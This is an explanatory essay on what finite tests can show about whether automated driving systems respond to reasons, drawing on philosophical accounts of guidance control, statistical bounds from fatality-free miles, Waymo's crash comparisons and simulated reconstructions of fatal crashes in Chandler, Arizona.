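# Testing whether an autonomous system responds to reasons: what finite tests of automated vehicles can show

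## What it means to respond to reasons, and what kind of claim a test must support

In the philosophy of free will, a decision process is reasons-responsive if it would recognise relevant reasons and act on them across a range of possible situations. A driver who brakes because a child has stepped off the kerb has responded to one reason on one occasion. Calling her reasons-responsive means that she would also have braked for a child coming from the other side, or for an old man, and would have driven on had the road been clear. Philosophers call this a modal claim, a claim about what would or could happen rather than what has happened. Most of the situations it covers never occur.

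Engineers, regulators and ethicists now also make modal claims about machines, especially automated vehicles. For machines, they want evidence, mostly from tests, and they can run only a finite number of them. How well those tests can support a claim depends on whether it covers one possible situation, all of them, or a good spread of them. The philosophical accounts are useful here because the philosophers who developed them had to choose among these options.

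### Guidance control

The best-known account comes from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determine all of it, and they ask what kind of control responsibility requires. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates their answer with two cars. In each, the driver wants to turn right, steers right and goes right. The first car works properly, and its driver could have gone left. The second has a hidden fault that would have made it go right even if the driver had tried to steer elsewhere. He never tries, so the fault has no effect, and he guides the car just as the first driver does. Fischer calls what the two drivers share guidance control. He calls the power to go another way regulative control, and he thinks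 responsibility does not require it.

On the account Todd and Tognazzini (2008) summarize in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that produces the behaviour, and Fischer means little more by the word than the "way" an action comes about. Anyone who asks what the agent would have done, given a good reason to do something else, has to hold the mechanism fixed. Suppose a neurosurgeon stands ready to stimulate a man's brain if he wavers. What he would do under stimulation is no evidence about his ordinary deliberation, because a different mechanism would be producing his behaviour. Ownership, the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own, concerns how agents see themselves and is not central here.

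Responsiveness to reasons consists of receptivity, which is recognising that a fact counts for or against an action, and reactivity, which is behaving as the recognised reason requires. A person can be receptive to a reason without reacting to it. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see clearly that he ought to go out and help someone lying in the street, and still stay indoors.

How much of each does responsibility take? Fischer (1987), in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, had distinguished a strong version of responsiveness from a weak one. With Ravizza he later rejected both as the standard for responsibility and put a moderate version between them. Write S for the set of possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism operates. Then the versions are these:

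- Strong responsiveness: in every scenario in S that lies closest to what actually happened, the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.
- Weak responsiveness: in at least one scenario in S, however remote, the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.
- Moderate responsiveness: the scenarios in S in which the agent recognises the reason form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons, and in at least one scenario in S the agent also does otherwise because of the reason.

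The strong version would excuse too many people. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Thomas, who has promised to fetch a friend from the airport and knows he ought to go, but stays at home to watch one of his favourite films on television. The closest scenario in which Thomas has sufficient reason to do something else is the one he is in, and he doesn't do it. So he is not strongly responsive, yet he is plainly to blame.

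The weak version counts too many agents as responsive to reasons. McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, mentions an agent whose decision to help a man depends only on whether the man is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. Such an agent does otherwise in several scenarios, but adding more scenarios of the same kind would not make the agent any saner.

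Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate why with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million. Her sensitivity to prices then seems so mysterious that one hesitates to hold her responsible for the purchase. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs and judges whether her pattern of recognition makes sense. The pattern need not be perfect, and they leave it to judgment how much regularity is enough. For acting on reasons, they require only one scenario in which the agent does so. They defend this low bar by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece". For anyone planning tests, that claim is both the most tempting step in the theory and the most doubtful.

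### From persons to driving systems

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) applied the idea to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with the debate on autonomous weapons, which many states and campaigners wanted to keep under "meaningful human control" without having a detailed theory of what that meant. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so a commander's or driver's decision passes through sensors, software and other people before it takes effect. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of this larger mechanism. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them accountable for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them.

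They take their definition of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a person knows something only if her belief would also have matched the truth in other circumstances. For a military system that reports whether children are present at a target, this gives two conditionals: if no children were present, the system would not report any, and if children were present, it would. Both conditionals concern what would happen, and no number of correct reports entails either of them.

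Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets every new picture right. It has actually learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. It would answer "wolf" if shown a husky in the snow, so even while all its answers were correct, it was false that it would have rejected a non-wolf. To track wolves, it would have to satisfy both conditionals, accepting wolves and rejecting non-wolves, in a "great variety of possible worlds", including those with snow and those with green vegetation.

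That phrase roughly specifies how many scenarios tracking must cover, which is far more than one but not all. In this, tracking closely resembles Fischer and Ravizza's understandable pattern. It is more demanding than moderate responsiveness in one respect, because the system must act on reasons as well as register them across a great variety of scenarios. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that a system be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody must be able to show that it is. They admit that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

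They give no figure for the required level, and on their view no single figure would work, because the level depends on the setting. A care robot should arguably respond more readily to a person's distress than a service robot in a shop. For automated driving, they suggest that the system should always comply with all traffic rules, and sometimes with some of the unwritten conventions of the road. These demands are logically very different, and a test programme that suits one will not suit the other.

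It is harder to say what belongs to the mechanism for a car than for a person. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) treat the people involved, the vehicle, the traffic environment and the legal and social rules as parts of the driving system, and they want every part to respond to reasons. For a driverless taxi, the mechanism may then include a distant employee who advises the vehicle when it gets stuck. If so, a track test without that employee examines a different mechanism from the one that will carry passengers.

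Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, sound or not, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. That seems right for a car, because a passenger's hurry and his belief that the road is clear do not justify driving on when a child is standing there. Researchers at Delft have since tried to measure tracking directly.

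An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. Its operational design domain is the range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A scenario describes a course of events in traffic, with parameters such as speeds and distances that a tester can vary. One scenario therefore covers a vast number of the philosophers' possible situations, and each run tests one of them. A pass criterion is the rule for deciding whether behaviour in a test counts as correct. Whoever writes it takes a position on which facts are sufficient reasons for which actions.

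### What one pass and one failure can settle

Suppose a tester sends a dummy child into the road in front of an ADS travelling at 40 km/h in daylight, and the vehicle stops. Since anything that has happened is possible, this one test would seem to establish a claim of the weak form, that in some scenario this mechanism recognises a child in the road as a reason to stop, and stops.

A pass establishes even the most modest modal claim only if the vehicle stopped because of the child dummy. It might have stopped because a light further on had turned red, or because a sensor fault triggered a precautionary halt. Nozick's pair of conditionals suggests running the test again without the dummy to see whether the vehicle drives on. If it does, the contrast is good evidence that the dummy caused the stop, but removing the dummy also removes its shadow and the rail it runs on, and the vehicle may have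 responded to one of those instead. The claim therefore rests on a judgment about causes that the pass alone does not settle.

Failures, meanwhile, do little to refute a claim of the weak form. Even if the vehicle hits the dummy fifty times, it might still respond in some untried scenario, and a tester could rule that out only by trying every scenario on a finite list. The weak claim is therefore of little use to a pedestrian, because it is easy to establish and hard to refute.

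Coates and Swenson measure how reactive people are by how close the nearest possible scenario in which they do react is to the actual one. They compare Thomas with Marcia, who breaks the same promise because she is depressed. Marcia is weakly reactive, because she would have left her flat for a million dollars or if it had been on fire. Thomas scores much higher, because he would have kept his promise if the film had been duller. The same measure applies to vehicles. An ADS that brakes for a child only when the child stands motionless in the middle of an empty, sunlit road is weakly reactive, much as Marcia is.

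The reverse is true of a claim about every scenario, which a single failure can refute. Strong responsiveness concerns all the closest scenarios, but there is no agreed way to measure closeness in traffic. A tester does better to state a range, such as every child who steps out more than 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at up to 50 km/h on a dry road in daylight. The tester is then free to search that range for a failure. A failure refutes the claim only if the run was inside the range, the vehicle was running the software that the claim is about, and the pass criterion was sound, so that stopping was the right thing to do. If the run was a simulation, the failure must also not be a product of the simulator.

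A thousand passed tests cannot show that a system would pass in every situation, because distance and speed vary continuously and infinitely many combinations remain untried. To show that, one would have to either limit the possible situations to a finite list and test them all, or prove it from the system's mechanism.

Most of the claims that people care about fall between "some" and "every". For example, "This ADS reliably gives way to children" is a claim about a regular pattern, so a single test result can't prove or refute it. Even a failure is compatible with the claim, because Fischer and Ravizza allow for mistakes, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold. Testers have to support such a claim by induction from tested cases to untested ones, and the induction is only as strong as the grounds for thinking that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

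Those grounds may be statistical. If the tester has drawn the runs at random from the same traffic that the vehicle will meet, the results limit how often it is likely to fail in that traffic. Or the grounds may come from knowing enough about how the mechanism works to conclude that what held at 40 km/h and at 60 will hold at 50. Everyone relies on such knowledge about people without noticing. Nobody checks whether a concert-goer who balks at $5 million would also balk at $6 million. The same kind of assumption about the wolf classifier was false, and its perfect score did not reveal the error.

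Failures that cluster in one kind of case can undermine a claim about a pattern even when the average stays high. Suppose a vehicle gives way in 99 per cent of runs, and all the failures involve children in dark coats at dusk. A reasonable observer would want those failures explained before calling the vehicle responsive to children.

A test of behaviour also examines receptivity and reactivity together. When the vehicle stops because of the child, it has both registered the reason and acted on it. When it fails to stop, the behaviour alone doesn't show which step went wrong, so the tester has to check the logs to see whether the perception software detected a child.

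### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. If so, testing reactivity would be far easier, because one response would prove a general capacity. They reason that acting on a recognised reason draws on a single power to turn reasons into choices and choices into behaviour, and that this power is the same whatever the reason. A mechanism that reacts in one scenario therefore has the power, and it also has it in the actual case, where the same mechanism operates. They treat receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, differently. Recognising one reason doesn't guarantee recognising the next, so they require a pattern of recognition but only one instance of reaction.

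A tester who accepted this could conclude from a single stop, made for the right cause, that the vehicle can act on every reason it registers and that the remaining tests need only cover perception.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding because of it. But he fears fire even more than the outdoors, and he would have gone outside if the house had been on fire that day. The definition requires only one such scenario, so Fred counts as reactive and, it seems, as morally responsible for missing the wedding. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result but distinguish responsibility from blame, and say they would not be inclined to blame Fred. His urge to stay in is strong but not irresistible, which separates him from someone whose brain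 another person is manipulating. In a footnote they repeat that a mechanism that reacts to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, so Fred's mechanism can respond even to the wedding.

This may be good enough for a theory of responsibility, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Fred can, in some sense, go out, but he probably won't appear at the wedding. Fischer (2006) more or less grants this in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* when he writes that an agent who can react to any reason may have great difficulty doing so in a particular context. In the same article he is open to a stricter requirement based on "spheres of responsiveness", where a reaction in an outer sphere might not be enough. McKenna had also called for a stronger reactivity condition. By 2010 Fischer was willing to give up the "all of a piece" claim if necessary, since his main conclusions would hold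 without it.

Todd and Tognazzini's objection concerns how agents recognise reasons. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he is unable to see this about yours. His mechanism recognises reasons across a wide range of scenarios and often acts on them, so it meets the definition, even though he could not recognise the one reason that mattered. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that recognition also generalises, at least within one type of reason. This reply has some force, since a friend who sees that he wronged Jim by breaking a promise can surely see the same about Jill. But Todd and Tognazzini then make Tony blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, and put him in a situation where pain is the only reason to hold back. They propose adding a condition that there must be a scenario in which the same mechanism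 operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognises it. Testers could adopt that as a working rule, so that anyone who claims a vehicle responds to ambulances must have included ambulances in the tests.

The inference from reacting to one reason to being able to react to all of them is even weaker for engineered systems. It is appealing if we picture a person with a single will that every recognised reason must pass through, but a driving system need not work that way. Engineers can build one from separate components that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and work the brakes, with different routines for traffic lights and pedestrians. Some decisions may also go through a remote employee. When a car stops at a red light, it uses its traffic-light routine and its brakes. Because every stop uses the brakes, this is evidence that they work in general, and to that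 extent one reaction does bear on others. But the stop provides no evidence about routines that didn't run. For example, Waymo's robotaxis routinely stop at red lights, yet they drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

The line between recognising a reason and acting on it is also unclear. Suppose an ADS correctly labels an ambulance, but its planning software treats it like any other van. One engineer will say the system recognised a reason and failed to act on it. Another will say that labelling the vehicle "ambulance" does not amount to recognising a reason to pull over, so the system failed in receptivity. If the first engineer is right, a defender of the "all of a piece" claim has to hold that the vehicle could have pulled over, because it has pulled over for other things, but that would not help anyone repair the software.

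A single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into steering and braking has no visibly separate parts, but that does not give it the unity the argument needs. The wolf classifier had no separate routine for snow either, and its success with one set of pictures did not carry over to a husky in the snow.

Even holding the mechanism fixed takes more care with a machine. Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking about the agent as he was at the time. Fischer replied that the same puzzle would come back, since one would still have to determine what belongs to the agent as he was. For people, Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases. For an ADS, one can do better by writing down the software version, the sensors and the staffing. But then, strictly speaking, every update produces a new mechanism, and the earlier passes apply only to the old one. An engineer who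 wants to carry them over has to argue that the update left the relevant components alone, which is possible only where the components are separate. That separateness also undermines the inference that a system that responds to one reason will respond to another.

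## Counting miles: what driving without a fatal crash shows

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and their crash record is the best-known evidence for their safety. The record helps estimate how often, per mile, such a vehicle would be involved in a death or an injury if it kept driving as it has so far. A regulator deciding whether to allow a robotaxi service needs to know that rate. The record is much less informative about whether the vehicle responds to any particular reason.

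### The zero-failure bound

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, asked how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Human drivers set a hard benchmark because deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

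Let p be the chance of a fatality in any one mile. If every mile carries the same chance and the miles are independent of each other, the chance of driving n miles without a fatality is (1 − p)^n. For a very small p that is almost exactly e^(−pn). Now suppose the vehicle is only as safe as the average human driver. How far must it go before a clean record would be a fluke with a probability of 5 per cent? Set e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

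n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

With p at 1.09 per 100 million, n comes to about 275 million miles.

Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. It means that a vehicle at least as deadly as the average human driver would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record. It doesn't mean that the vehicle is 95 per cent likely to be safer than the average human driver, since that also depends on how likely it was to be safer before any miles were counted.

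Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Injuries are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without one would be enough.

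On a mailing list for system-safety specialists, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the same distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could know before allowing vehicles to operate on a large scale. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare bad ones. Both men have a point, because a large fleet can collect the miles quickly, but the public has to share the road with it while it does.

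### Three assumptions

The formula treats each mile as an independent trial, like a coin toss. This requires that the expected number of failures grow in proportion to the distance driven, and that one failure not make another more likely (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). Fleets of identical cars can violate the second condition. If a certain kind of fog confuses the perception software, it will do so in every car in the city on the same evening. Ten thousand miles driven that evening are then closer to one trial than to ten thousand, and a year without such fog doesn't test for this failure.

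The software must also stay the same while the miles accumulate, but developers keep updating it. If an update creates a new mechanism, as it does on a strict reading of Fischer and Ravizza's account, the count should restart.

Finally, predicting future safety from past driving assumes that both have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic. For example, driving in Phoenix in summer without a fatal crash is weak evidence that the system will be safe in Boston in January.

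Strigini concedes that these assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every mile counts in full, whoever makes it is overoptimistic.

### Adding what was known beforehand

Engineers already have some confidence in a car before they test it on public roads. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines how much road testing adds to that confidence. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem because it requires only beliefs that assessors can defend. Of all the priors compatible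 with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

In the team's main example, the assessor supplies three numbers:

- An engineering goal, written ε: a fatality rate one hundredth of the human one.
- The assessor's confidence before any road testing, written θ, that the vehicle already meets this goal: 90 per cent.
- A floor below which the rate can't fall, because tyres burst and engines fail whatever the software does: one fatality in 10^15 miles.

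If nobody has died, the least favourable prior places the 90 per cent exactly at the goal. It places the other 10 per cent only just above the human rate p, where clean miles do least to rule it out. After n clean miles, the odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver are:

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95 per cent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. They start at 9 to 1, so the driving only has to slightly more than double them, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the 95 per cent used for the 69 million figure is the probability that the vehicle is safe enough, given the prior.

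The prior accounts for the whole reduction in miles. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident has prior odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. By the same formula, the two methods require the same number of miles when θ is about one half, and an assessor who starts out 95 per cent confident needs none.

To justify 90 per cent confidence that an untried car is a hundred times safer than people, Zhao and colleagues hope to rely mainly on safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning, such as a simple monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional methods, then look up how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures would add some confidence. But in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing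 the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues called the problem of supporting strong enough priors unsolved. Betschinske and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for shortening road tests and found that all of them had serious gaps and none could fully replace the tests.

With this method and these beliefs, no number of miles without a fatal crash can support a claim that the fatality rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower rate.

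With the team's formula and the human benchmark, a single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After one fatality, the least favourable prior moves the 90 per cent from the goal down to the floor, where a death would be almost impossible. The death therefore counts heavily in favour of the other hypothesis, that the car is worse than human drivers. Much of the increase depends on the floor, which hardly matters while nobody has died. If the assessor sets the floor a thousand times higher, at one fatality in 10^12 miles, the distance falls to about 0.9 billion miles. One death does increase the distance needed, but an assessor should hesitate to quote the exact figure.

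### When the software changes

Zhao and colleagues treat an update as a question about two failure rates. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the company now wants to release version B. How much of A's record carries over depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles B needs |
|---|---|
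| 100 per cent | none |
| 99 per cent | about 19 million |
| 80 per cent | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred therefore adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles B would need if the assessor threw A's record away and started afresh. This is because the 69 million figure requires 90 per cent confidence that B itself meets the engineering goal, while here the assessor holds only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

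A company might point instead to a history of steady improvement. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a human supervisor takes over from the software. The better models predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They found these forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. That decision concerns the latest version of the software, and a forecast based on earlier versions can't show that the latest update made things worse until something goes wrong. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety because, as the software improves, supervisors may trust it more, watch it less closely and fail to take over when they should.

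The arithmetic quantifies the problem that updates create by changing the mechanism, but does not solve it. To be 99 per cent confident that an update did no harm, an assessor must know what the engineers changed and what the change affects, or test the new version in some other way.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service. Its crash-data web page, *Safety Impact*, gives a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If the company kept adding about 50 million miles a quarter, it passed 350 million around the end of November.

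A fleet has now driven the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that doesn't complete their test. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo acknowledges this and publishes no separate comparison for fatalities. The national rate also includes country roads, motorways and motorcycles, so it is the wrong benchmark for a service whose published comparison covers only city streets.

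There are enough data for less severe crashes. In the table below, the expected number is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
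| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts every such crash in which its vehicle made contact with another road user or object, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was standing in a valid parking space. The human figures come from police records of crashes in the same counties, excluding those on motorways. Waymo's researchers weight these figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for reported injuries, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. They don't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployment, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

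The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. They leave out any error in the benchmark, which Waymo can't adjust for the time of day and which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's cars may beat that average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set them off in its own vehicles are down by 95 per cent.

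Researchers outside the company have also found a smaller but still large reduction. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every crash that operators of driverless cars reported to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Because the judgments were subjective, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. They still had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

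The institute's results vary widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates below the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has a larger reduction than Phoenix or Los Angeles, with injury crashes down by 90 per cent. The studies count different crashes over different years, and the choice of benchmark probably also explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's weighting gives San Francisco a human injury-crash rate more than three times that of Phoenix.

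Even the lower estimates leave little doubt that these cars have had fewer crashes on these streets than human drivers have. The evidence is for the whole service, including the remote staff who answer the cars' requests for information, and it averages over many software versions. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. It says it judges each new release by a separate process before deployment, so by its own account the crash statistics confirm past release decisions but are not the basis for the next one.

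The reduction is also uneven across types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are down by 96 per cent and those with pedestrians by 93 per cent, but injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another are down by only 48 per cent. In many of those, the other driver may have been the one who hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers do, while other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40 per cent less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage figures and so can include every company that reports crashes. It also points to a relative fall in junction and single-vehicle crashes. Figures by crash type are more relevant to whether a system responds to reasons, but "pedestrian" is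 still a very broad category, covering children and adults, people on crossings and people lying in the road.

### One reason at a time

A fatality rate combines the risks from everything on the road that might call for a response. For each such reason to respond, let f be how often it arises per mile, q the chance that the vehicle fails to respond to it, and h the chance that such a failure ends in a death. The reason contributes f × q × h to the overall rate. If testers have shown that the overall rate is below p, they can conclude only that q is below p / (f × h) for that reason.

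That may be no limit at all for rare reasons. Suppose a reason arises once in 10 million miles, and one failure in fifty to respond to it is fatal. A vehicle that always ignored the reason would add only 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate, so it could still be much safer than people overall. The chance that ignoring the reason would cause no deaths over 275 million miles is about 58 per cent.

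The same holds for Waymo's injury statistics. When one of its robotaxis drives past a stopped school bus, as several did in 2025 and 2026, the event enters the comparison only if there is a crash.

Counting responses is better than counting crashes. In 275 million miles, a reason that arises once in 10 million miles will come up about 27 times. If the vehicle responds correctly every time, the zero-failure calculation, applied to encounters instead of miles, shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the vehicle fails in no more than about 10 per cent of such encounters. The table gives this bound for reasons of different frequency, and the distance needed to lower it to 1 per cent, which requires about 298 encounters without a failure.

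| The reason arises once in | Encounters in 275 million miles | Upper bound on failure rate if all are passes | Miles needed for a bound of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,750 | 0.1% | 30 million |
| 1 million miles | 275 | 1.1% | 300 million |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 10% | 3 billion |
| 100 million miles | 3 | 63% | 30 billion |

Even this overstates the evidence. Someone has to find the encounters in the recordings, and a system that fails to recognise a reason can't be relied on to log the encounter. The encounters must also be similar enough to count as trials of the same thing. And, as with the dummy child, a pass counts only if the reason caused the vehicle's behaviour.

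### Probability or closeness

One might reply that rare reasons deserve little weight because they are rare. Whether that is right depends partly on what a risk is, which philosophers disagree about.

In his 2015 article *Risk*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued that the risk of a bad event depends on how close the event is, meaning how little about the actual world would have to be different for it to happen. The usual view is that risk depends on how probable the event is. Pritchard imagines two hidden bombs, each with odds of fourteen million to one against exploding. One will explode if a certain set of numbers comes up in the national lottery. The other will explode only after a series of bizarre events, including the Queen of England spontaneously speaking a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. He thinks the lottery bomb is the greater risk, because only a few balls would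 have to fall differently for it to explode, whereas the world would have to be very different for the other bomb to explode.

Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach replied in *Varieties of Risk* (2020) that closeness is ill suited to the purposes for which people need a notion of risk. An insurer, for example, may need to compare the total risk from a thousand small dangers with the risk from one large one, but closeness has no agreed scale and nobody knows how to add it up. Closeness also gives odd results in hindsight. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so any crash that happened would count as having been the greatest possible risk.

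Ebert, Smith and Durbach keep the probabilistic notion of risk and add one based on what is normal. On the second notion, an event is more of a risk the less special explanation it would need if it happened. This also accounts for the difference between the two bombs. Some set of numbers has to come up in the lottery, so the set that does needs no special explanation, but the Queen speaking Polish would need one.

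Mileage is evidence about probability. It weights each situation by how often it occurs in traffic, which is the right weighting for estimating next year's deaths. Reasons-responsiveness is a different kind of claim, and closeness has been part of it from the start, because strong responsiveness concerns the nearest scenarios in which there is reason to do otherwise. Suppose a child waits at the kerb every morning as a robotaxi goes by. She may never step out, so the mileage record may never include that situation. But it is only one step away, and anyone asking about the car's responsiveness wants to know whether it would brake. The objections to closeness as a measure of risk don't apply here, because this use of closeness doesn't require adding it up across scenarios.

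Mileage has a further weakness. Counting passes can make a failure improbable, but it takes some knowledge of the mechanism to make a failure abnormal, so that it would need an explanation. Suppose a car has given way to 27 ambulances out of 27 and then blocks the twenty-eighth. The record made that fairly unlikely, but if nobody knew why the car gave way before, its failure now needn't be puzzling, any more than the end of a losing streak is. If engineers knew how the software detects a siren and what it does next, and had checked both, the failure would need an explanation.

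A tester can stage or simulate the rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Meeting 298 of these encounters by chance would take 3 billion miles, but staging them on a track might take a few weeks, and simulating them on a computer takes far less time. If the aim is to estimate a failure rate, the tester can correct the simulated results for the encounters' rarity. The bound from these tests applies to encounters like the ones tested. Whether it also applies to the street depends on how well the tester has copied whatever the vehicle responds to.

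## Putting the automated driver into recorded crashes: scenario-based simulation

Fatal crashes are rare in any one city, but the police document them, so engineers can reconstruct a crash in simulation and replace a driver with automated driving software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo ran part of its taxi service. The six researchers, who all worked for Waymo, tested whether its system would have crashed in the position of each driver they could replace. Their results describe the software of February 2021 and are now out of date, but the method shows well what a counterfactual simulation can establish.

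### The Chandler crashes

The team started with all 107 fatal collisions recorded in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one of these because the road had changed too much since the crash. In each of the remaining 91 crashes, they looked only at the first two parties to collide, which gave 166 candidates for replacement. They excluded 56 that were not ordinary passenger vehicles, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and another 19 because Waymo had no suitable map of the route or the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

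An outside engineering firm reconstructed how everyone involved had moved before the impact, using police reports, scene diagrams, photographs and sometimes data recorders or surveillance footage. The firm's staff did not know the work's purpose or that it was for Waymo, so they could not bias the reconstructions in the company's favour.

Scanlon and colleagues labeled each party as either the initiator or the responder. The initiator started the conflict by doing something surprising, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder then had to react. These labels do not indicate legal fault.

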